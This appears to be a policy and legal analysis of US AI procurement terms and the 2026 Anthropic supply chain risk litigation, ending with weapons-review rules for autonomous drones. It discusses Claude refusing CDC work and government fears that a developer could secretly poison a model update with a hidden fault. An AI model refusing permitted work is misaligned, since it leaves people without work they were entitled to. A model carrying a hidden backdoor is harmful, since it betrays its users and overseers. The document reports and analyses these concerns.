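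The announcement mentions no limits other than lawfulness, but the eight agreements may contain others and may differ from one another. Some of these companies develop models, while others mainly provide chips or host other companies' models, so they would have different things to restrict. OpenAI has published parts of an earlier agreement that contain more conditions than the announcement suggests. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) criticised the department for telling Congress and the public so little about how it uses the tools.

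### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the civilian government, tried to adopt a similar standard in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The clause would also have barred the system from refusing tasks because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but it would not have required the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights.

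That exception would have made the choice between removal and restriction very important. A supplier would probably have had to switch off a separate classifier that blocked lawful requests, but it could have delivered a model that had never learned virology. Refusals trained into the model are harder to classify. The draft did not allow them, because they come from the supplier's policy, but it also did not require retraining, which is the only way to remove them.

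The draft would also have made it harder for a developer to notice misuse. The developer's staff could have looked at the government's requests and the model's answers only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and would have had to log each occasion. This is a reasonable protection for tax or medical records, but a developer would have had difficulty showing that it needed to check an agency's compliance with a use limit in order to provide the service.

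After companies objected to the draft's breadth, GSA published a revised version on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and asked for comments by 3 August. The revision pulled back from the licence for any lawful government purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

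The final clause came out on 28 September and took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from the standard rules that contracting officers can use at once. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It still overrides any of the supplier's commercial terms that conflict with it, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains. Since the clause now deals mainly with data, a policy against weapon design should conflict with it less often than with the March draft.

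*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a system and suspend its use at any time. A civilian agency that finds a model too restrictive can therefore stop using it, but the right to suspend use does not include a right to make the supplier lift the restriction.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI has published more of its Pentagon contract than its competitors have of theirs, though only in extracts. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three "red lines" and quotes the contract terms meant to protect them, but those terms are narrower than the red lines.

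| OpenAI's red line | What the published terms forbid |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained" monitoring of US persons' private information; since 2 March, also intentional domestic surveillance of US persons |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Making decisions for which the same authorities require a person's approval |

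The contract first permits use of the system "for all lawful purposes", in line with operational requirements and established safety protocols. Most of the limits refer to rules outside the contract, so if no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the published term doesn't forbid the model from directing it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) notes that the department's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is unclear from the extracts whether that policy requires human control.

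Repeating the law in a contract still has some use. OpenAI normally could not sue over a violation of a stranger's constitutional rights, but Tillipman points out that it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own agreement. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract.

OpenAI also claims that the contract fixes today's standards, so the department could not loosen its policy later and then use the model more freely. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) took up this claim within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*. If the claim is correct, a use could be lawful and still break the contract, which would be a substantial gain for OpenAI.

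The published wording gives the claim limited support. It cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, which Tillipman reads as a sign that the parties may have meant that version. But that date appears in a sentence about testing, and the sentence that forbids the model to direct weapons refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", without a date. The surveillance terms cite statutes by year of enactment, but lawyers ordinarily do this, and Congress has since amended these statutes. Unless an unpublished part of the contract adopts all these rules as they stood at signing, the department could argue that the limits change when the rules do.

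### The surveillance amendment

Critics first criticized the word "private". Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reported that the original terms did not explicitly forbid collecting Americans' publicly available information. Anthropic had wanted a ban on collecting such information in bulk, including the records that agencies buy from data brokers.

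OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the military may use public information only for authorised national security missions, under strict oversight and privacy limits. That reply relied on the law, which critics had complained allows too much. Altman sounded less sure of the original terms. Asked on 28 February whether he was worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal, he answered, "Yes, I am," and said the company would fight if it had to.

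The amendment of 2 March addressed the critics' concerns better. It forbids the "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons, including through the use of commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI also reported an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. OpenAI therefore obtained in writing much of what Anthropic had asked for on purchased data.

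The new ban opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which might only describe the ban or might limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman leans towards the second reading because the rest of the agreement leaves interpretation to the government. But the amendment also states that the department understands the ban to cover purchased data. OpenAI could cite that statement in a dispute, and the department would find it hard to explain away.

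The other doubt concerns the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to map everyone who has been in touch with a suspect abroad, and the answer includes detailed profiles of 200 Americans. The analyst was looking for foreigners, so the department might say it had not intentionally surveilled them. Tillipman suggests the contract should define surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products, or at least require some procedure whenever they appear.

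### How much OpenAI's control of the cloud adds

Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on running the model in the cloud, behind its safety stack, which it claims lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It says that other developers have relied mainly on usage policies, and that it has not supplied a version of the model without safety training.

OpenAI argues that a cloud model could not power an autonomous weapon, because the weapon would have to carry the model on board. This is plausible for a missile in its last seconds of flight or a drone whose radio link an enemy is jamming. It is less convincing for a system that picks targets in a data centre and sends them to a weapon. Bloomberg Government similarly notes that cloud networks can run automated decision-making, though they are also easier to cut off. It also reports that OpenAI is part of a team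 competing in a Pentagon prize challenge on drone swarms, in which OpenAI's models turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI says this fits its policy, and a person does give the commands, but the example shows that a model can help operate weapons without being inside them.

Verification is also harder than OpenAI suggests. A classifier can probably recognise a request to track a named American, but it is much less likely to detect whether an officer will check the target list before anyone fires, or whether an analyst has an authorised foreign intelligence purpose. Whether a use breaks the contract depends on these facts, and most of them never appear in a prompt. OpenAI's cleared staff may know more, but the company has not said what they can see or whom they may tell.

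### What suppliers may have to disclose

Rules that the Pentagon issued in October 2026 may give the buyer a clearer view of a developer's restrictions. They implement President Trump's executive order against what he calls "woke AI". According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, they give officials standard contract language based on two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a language model should prioritize accuracy and admit uncertainty, and under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant answers towards an ideology.

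Suppliers may have to provide their acceptable use policies, documentation for the model and a way to report bad outputs. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation, safeguards and other controls on what the model produces. A supplier that receives written notice of an apparent violation has 15 business days to respond. The department intends to treat these duties as material terms, so a supplier that fails to fix a problem could be in breach of contract. Officials can adapt the language to each purchase, so suppliers may face quite different demands.

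The guidance concerns bias, but the same questions would uncover many restrictions on capabilities. An official who asks what a developer filtered out of its training data would learn about virology data as well as political content, so it would be harder for a developer to leave out a capability without telling the customer. This would also help honest developers, because a limit the customer accepted in writing is much easier to defend than one a soldier discovers while using the system.

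Officials might use the neutrality principle against safeguards. A model's refusal to help choose targets comes from a moral judgement, which someone could call ideological. The better reading of the principle is that a model that openly declines a task has not distorted an answer. OpenAI and its competitors would be wise to write that reading into their contracts.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

No breach of OpenAI's terms has become public, so nobody outside the Pentagon can yet tell how well they work. A case involving Microsoft shows how a company can enforce its terms against a military customer. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft bars customers from using its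 technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft learned of this from the newspaper report and then opened a second review. In May, after an earlier review, it had announced that it had no evidence of anyone using its products to harm people in Gaza. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and much of its other business with the military.

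The reviewers did not read the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They used Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and internal messages, and found support for parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not access.

Microsoft could act without a court because the services ran on its own computers, and it could disable some of them without ending the whole relationship. But the *Guardian* reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. A customer with a copy of its data and another supplier may lose little more than some time and money from such a cut-off.

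Microsoft was also in a stronger position than a Pentagon supplier would be, because Israel's defence ministry could not bar it from US government work. The drone company would have had neither advantage, since its software runs on the ministry's aircraft and the ministry may be its largest customer.

### Terms that someone could check

A use clause is easier to check if it forbids an event that a computer can record. Checking compliance with "no weapon use" requires a judgement about purpose. A rule that the drone's software may not send a position to any device on a weapons network is narrower, but breaches would appear in a log. The company could include both, using the broad term to state what it objects to and the narrow one to catch the most obvious breaches.

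Some of the necessary records may already exist. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the GSA clause requires multi-step systems to make a summary of their recorded steps and an audit trail available to the government. GSA wants these records so that agencies can supervise the model. An inspector could also use them to supervise the agency, if the contract named the inspector and protected the records from deletion.

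The developer probably shouldn't be the one to inspect classified work. The GSA clause defines a term for records that reveal an agency's workloads, priorities or methods, and anyone checking compliance with a use clause would want those records. A reviewer with a security clearance who does not report to the unit using the system, such as someone on the staff of the agency's inspector general, could read the logs and tell the developer only whether the customer had complied with the clause. The developer would have to trust the reviewer, but it would know far more than Anthropic did about the government version of Claude.

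Suppliers currently have most of the duties to report breaches. Under the GSA clause, a supplier must tell the government about a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it. OpenAI's published extracts contain no matching duty for the Pentagon to tell OpenAI. Adding one would place little burden on an honest customer. It would also help with by-products like the 200 profiles, because the analyst would have to report them regardless of intent.

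The contract should also set out a remedy stronger than a complaint but short of termination. Microsoft's decision to disable only certain services is a useful model. A developer and a defence ministry could agree to suspend one function after a suspected breach until a named arbitrator rules, with an exception for operations already under way. That exception would address much of Michael's worry about a tool that stops in the middle of a fight, though it would also let a ministry finish a use that the clause forbids.

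Publishing the use clause would not reveal any operations. Outsiders need to see the definitions, the date at which any outside law applies, and whether the permission or the safeguard prevails when the two conflict. OpenAI has released none of this, which is why lawyers are still arguing about what the company agreed to.

For the drone, compliance with even good terms would be hard to check. The logs would be on board, so the company would need the right to have someone inspect a sample of aircraft, and a ministry at war is unlikely to let anyone take them out of service for that.

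## Anthropic's refusal and the two court rulings

When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government acted against the company under two laws. Two federal courts ruled on those actions in 2026, less than a month apart, and reached opposite results.

### What Anthropic had restricted

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in her order of 27 August 2026, describes a relationship that was good for a long time. The department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then cleared it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth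 up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

The ordinary commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: safety training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and a usage policy that customers agree to. For Claude Gov, Anthropic kept the safety training, replaced the blocking safeguards with a monitor that could not intervene, and loosened the usage policy. By January 2026 the policy allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The two limits in dispute stayed in place throughout and depended on the contract alone.

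### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Judge Lin found the tone of these exchanges respectful throughout.

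Anthropic and the department disagreed about how an exception would work. Michael later declared that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get one. In his memorandum justifying the designation, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Both descriptions could be honest, because Anthropic may have offered exceptions to make its limits less rigid, but an officer who has to phone a supplier before acting does need its approval.

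On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or that anyone had compromised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, even though the first treated Anthropic as a danger to it.

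Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department and some others had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

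Agencies began complying that day, when the office that runs the federal workforce blocked access to Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders over the following days. The legal justification came later. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

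More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. These are Anthropic's own forecasts, but Judge Lin noted that the government had offered nothing to rebut them.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two laws. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) declined to suspend the government's action under the other law while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges weighed what they called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm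 to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of suppliers during a war.

### Whether the limits could make Claude fail

The department feared that a model might stop cooperating, and as support it had one clear example of Claude refusing government work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had trouble with the commercial version. Anthropic later told the department that the problem was "almost resolved". Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it disliked the solution.

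The CDC's experience is weak evidence about Claude Gov because Claude Gov had no safeguard that could block a request, though its training might still lead it to refuse one. An "any lawful use" clause would not have fixed the CDC's problem, since it doesn't retrain a model to answer. As the CDC case illustrates, an agency worried about refusals would do better to test the model on the agency's own work, report the failures and have the developer correct them.

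Michael's greater fear was that Anthropic would interfere deliberately. He warned in his memorandum that the company could "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed a red line. In a declaration of 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off.

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work, who explained that a deployed Claude Gov model does not change and that Anthropic has no access to it. The company also cannot patch the model as a maker of ordinary software might, because an improved Claude is a newly trained model that replaces the old one. Before a replacement, the department and the cloud companies test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and the department decides whether to install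 it.

The government did not contest any of this. By 24 March Michael had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and wrote only about the danger of updates. The government's lawyers later told Judge Lin that live access was "not DoW's true concern". They said the threat was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

That is harder to rule out, since tests can't cover every situation and a model could pass them all but still contain a hidden fault. Judge Lin replied that the government had produced no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and that its audit of the existing software had apparently found no tampering. Any supplier's model also carries this risk. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit told the lawyers at a hearing on 19 May, "The model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*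 (2026) noted that this was not unique to Anthropic.

The difference, then, was whether the department could trust Anthropic. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". That worry is reasonable, because Anthropic bases its limits on what it learns about each model. But the company would raise a new contractual red line in the next negotiation, and doing so would not disable a model the department had already installed.

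The department had also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Judge Lin found that the record did not show what troubled the executive, and that nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the use of Claude in the operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

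Both laws let the government exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases without the usual procedure for barring a contractor, but they are in different parts of the federal code and are worded differently. The second, called FASCSA after the act that created it, appears in the U.S. Code under *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
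|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Where the risk comes from | "An adversary" | A person |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Steps before acting | Consult officials, find in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | Obtain a joint recommendation from the agency's purchasing and information chiefs and give notice, unless the need is urgent |
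| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin found the designation unlawful | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

Judge Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks. Congress passed it after warnings that someone might slip counterfeit or malicious code into military systems, and the department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Michael had argued that Anthropic's contract terms met the definition because they gave the company an operational veto. In Judge Lin's view, a supplier that openly states which terms it will accept is not an adversary planning sabotage. She reasoned that if stubbornness in a negotiation were enough, the secretary could use the law against any supplier he found difficult.

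She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the power. He declared that milder measures were not available but never explained which ones he had considered, even in his letters to six congressional committees. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. The government replied that ending purchases would not keep Anthropic out of subcontracts, but Michael's memorandum had not raised that concern. Department rules also required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead.

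Judge Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext, partly because Michael had written them one business day after Hegseth announced the result. She set the designation aside. Anthropic lost one broader claim, that the president had no constitutional power to order agencies to stop using its products.

Miller's *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight* (2026) reports that Anthropic urged the D.C. Circuit to give weight to the district court's ruling, and that the government urged it not to. On 25 September Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe's law-firm analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved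 ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

Under that test, the majority did not have to decide whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything. It relied on the refusals at the health agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms. That evidence may refer to the executive's question about an operation. If so, the majority read the incident quite differently from Judge Lin, who found only an unexplained question that Amodei had since settled. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate in combat.

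*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a more critical account by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, send updates. The government had already dropped the claim that Anthropic could change Claude Gov once it was running. The majority also thought it significant that Anthropic had expressed concerns about the department's "AI-first" strategy.

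The judges disagreed most sharply about the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the catch-all at the end of the list must mean hostile conduct because sabotage and malicious functions come before it. The majority held that FASCSA requires no malice. It did not dispute Judge Lin's view that § 3252 does, but distinguished her ruling because that law is worded differently. According to Steptoe, Henderson thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as § 3252 and would therefore have ruled for Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, but that would not be a reason to dissent, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

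Each side has some support in the text. Lawyers often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, which favours Anthropic. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, so a judge could infer that the others do not require malice. The words "adversary" and "subvert" in the older law suggest hostility more strongly than "person" and "manipulate" do.

The majority also has a good practical argument. A model's failure puts a soldier in the same danger whether its maker is hostile or scrupulous, and it would be strange if the department had to prove bad motives before replacing a model it no longer trusted. But the department could already do that by not buying the model. The special power also keeps the supplier out of other companies' work for the department and attaches a label that Congress associated with sabotage. It makes sense to require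 stronger evidence for that than for changing suppliers.

The majority's reading could apply to many developers who leave out or limit a capability. If the drone company sold to the Pentagon and openly declined to supply a tracker, its refusal would be a negotiating position under Judge Lin's reading of § 3252. Under the majority's reading of FASCSA, however, the department could point out that the company trains every new version of the detector and might make it worse at some military task. The company could hardly prove that it never would. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics firm that will not send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer who does not pay.

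### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

The rulings also conflict on free speech, and the difference between the two laws explains less of this conflict. Both courts accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had then acted against the company, but they disagreed about whether the government acted because of the speech.

Judge Lin found that the speech was a substantial motive, mainly because officials had said so in writing. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in his post. In his memorandum, Michael attributed the rise in Anthropic's risk level partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The measures came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

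The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, and Judge Lin was not persuaded. The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a risk, and the emails contained no sign of distrust until the dispute became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract said. Judge Lin pointed out that, if so, the company could not have avoided the designation by accepting the department's terms, which makes it hard to attribute the designation to the contract dispute alone.

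Courts give the government more freedom to react to what its own employees and contractors say, because it has to manage its work. Judge Lin held that this looser standard did not apply, since a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies go well beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even if the standard had applied.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the D.C. Circuit majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. The majority concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic had refused a term the department considered essential. In their April order, the same judges had already called Anthropic's refusal the impetus for the decision, according to the excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

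The rulings differ partly because the courts reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from defence purchases, which is easier to connect to a failed contract than the president's order or Hegseth's boycott, both of which Judge Lin reviewed. Government lawyers had conceded to her that no statute authorised the boycott. But she also struck down the § 3252 designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day as the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, and for much the same purpose.

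Judge Lin's account fits the evidence better than the majority's. The refusal clearly mattered, since the threats would have been pointless without it. But Michael named the company's press statements among his reasons, so it is hard to see how they played no part, at least if his memorandum also informed the FASCSA decision. The majority could more easily have defended a finding that the department would have excluded Anthropic even if the company had said nothing in public.

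### Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond

The Constitution generally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it damages a company's reputation and takes away its right to compete for public contracts. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had received neither. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August, which held that the government should have warned the company Hesai before listing it as a "Chinese military company". There is an exception for emergencies, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but she saw no emergency here. She thought advance notice would have been particularly useful because Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's mistake about live access to the model.

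The D.C. Circuit majority held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards. It held that urgency justified the lack of earlier process, since war with Iran began within days of the dispute. FASCSA allows an agency to skip the usual advance steps to protect an urgent national security interest.

The dates suggest that the later opportunity offered little. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic received a notice on 4 March but not the full determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June and that Anthropic filed a second petition in case the first no longer covered it. Hegseth had written on the first day that the decision was "final", so there was little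 reason to expect a different answer.

The department also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while it excluded Anthropic. If Claude was safe enough to keep using in a war, the department could probably have given Anthropic a week to answer, even if a gradual phase-out was the only safe way to replace software that people rely on. In April, White House officials also discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly started using it. Judge Lin treated this as evidence that nobody truly regarded Anthropic as a saboteur. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the continued cooperation limited and was not persuaded by it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks that description is contrary to the facts.

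### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, repeating all the arguments that the three-judge panel had rejected. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *Lawfare* published the latest report on the request. Full courts seldom agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to be reheard, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks a rehearing is more likely than usual, given the dissent and the conflict with Judge Lin. The other judges may be less reluctant to second-guess Hegseth than Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who formed the majority. At the May hearing, both questioned whether a court could do so at all, according to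 Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The main legal question is whether an agency can use FASCSA against a supplier that has acted openly and without malice. If the full court agrees with Henderson that it cannot, Anthropic wins on the statute, and the judges need not decide whether the government punished it for speaking. If they agree with Katsas about the statute, they will have to address the speech and notice claims, on which the two existing rulings are hardest to reconcile. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Judge Lin's court, had paused the government's appeal against her March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit's decision would not bind the Ninth Circuit, which could answer the constitutional questions differently.

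Neither answer would force the department to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. The open question is how much the government can do to a developer after deciding not to buy from it.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling stands in the meantime, so a contractor that uses Claude in its work for the department may have to report that use and stop it if the department says so. How widely the exclusion applies is unclear. Steptoe pointed out in October that the department had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do before the exclusion can take broad effect. The department had also suggested that contractors could not use Anthropic's products on certain systems even for work outside its contracts, which may be more than FASCSA allows.

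## How governments and public funders review weapon-relevant features

Governments have separate procedures for deciding whether a weapon that picks its own targets would be lawful and reliable enough to use, and the ministry that wants the weapon usually runs them. Neither court in the Anthropic case had to decide those questions. Civilian research funders also have reviewers, but they see a project years earlier, when it may not look like a weapon.

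### The legal review of new weapons

The most widely shared rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new means and methods of warfare, so a new way of using old equipment can trigger a review.

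The treaty leaves the rest to each state. Military lawyers usually conduct the review, sometimes with engineers and doctors. They look at the weapon's design, intended use and test results. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it would cause needless suffering and whether its users could aim it only at military targets. States don't have to publish the result, and few do.

If the reviewing lawyers find that a weapon is always illegal, the project should end. Otherwise they may attach a condition, such as a ban on using the weapon in towns, which limits its use without removing any of its capabilities.

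Legal review would not address most of what worried Anthropic. Amodei's main fear is an army of drones that never disobeys. A lawyer would ask whether those drones could tell soldiers from civilians, and would have little reason to object if they could. Surveillance software is not ordinarily a weapon, so lawyers would probably never review it.

Machine learning also makes the lawyer's work harder. Someone who approves an artillery shell can expect next year's shells to behave the same way, but a company might retrain a drone's detector every month, and each version could make different mistakes. Somebody then has to decide how big a change makes the drone a new weapon.

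The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its Defense Department requires legal reviews anyway and has added a review by more senior officials for some autonomous weapons.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets the rules for the senior review. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The weapon counts as autonomous even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

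The US Defense Department's directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice unless it is exempt. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The first approval comes before formal development, from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The second comes before fielding, from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. For most projects, formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, so the developer may have settled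 the basic design before any of these officials sees it.

A working group supports them, with members from the offices responsible for policy, purchasing, research, law, AI and testing, and from the Joint Staff. All members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, which excludes the company that trained the model and outside ethicists. The directive does not require the department to publish its decisions or disclose how many it has made.

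Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend a staffed base, vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only objects, not people, as targets;
- supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

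These weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or cyber systems, so an AI system that broke into an enemy's network without supervision would not need the senior review, whatever damage it could do.

### The rescue drone becomes a weapon

Suppose the US Army hires an integrator to put the rescue company's software on an armed drone. Whether senior officials review the drone depends on what the Army wants it to do.

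| Version | Probable category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone that searches for missing people | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed drone that follows and hits a truck the operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed drone that defends a staffed base against incoming drones, with a supervisor | Exempt local defence | No |
| Armed drone that searches an area and attacks any launcher of a listed model | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

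The first version already has a person detector and may also have the tracking module. The company decides whether to include these components, and no weapons reviewer takes part in that decision.

The second version could find possible targets, rank them, follow them and guide the drone to impact. The Department of Defense still treats it as semi-autonomous if the operator decides which target to attack. A confirmation button can therefore exempt a project from the senior review, so the integrator has a good reason to include one. Testing and training should address whether the operator has time to think before pressing it.

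For the fourth version, the Army wants to send the drone into a ten-kilometre square where the enemy jams radio signals, with orders to attack any missile launcher of one model. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a group, but a type of tank is too general. Choosing a launcher model therefore doesn't count as selecting a target, so the Army has to request approval.

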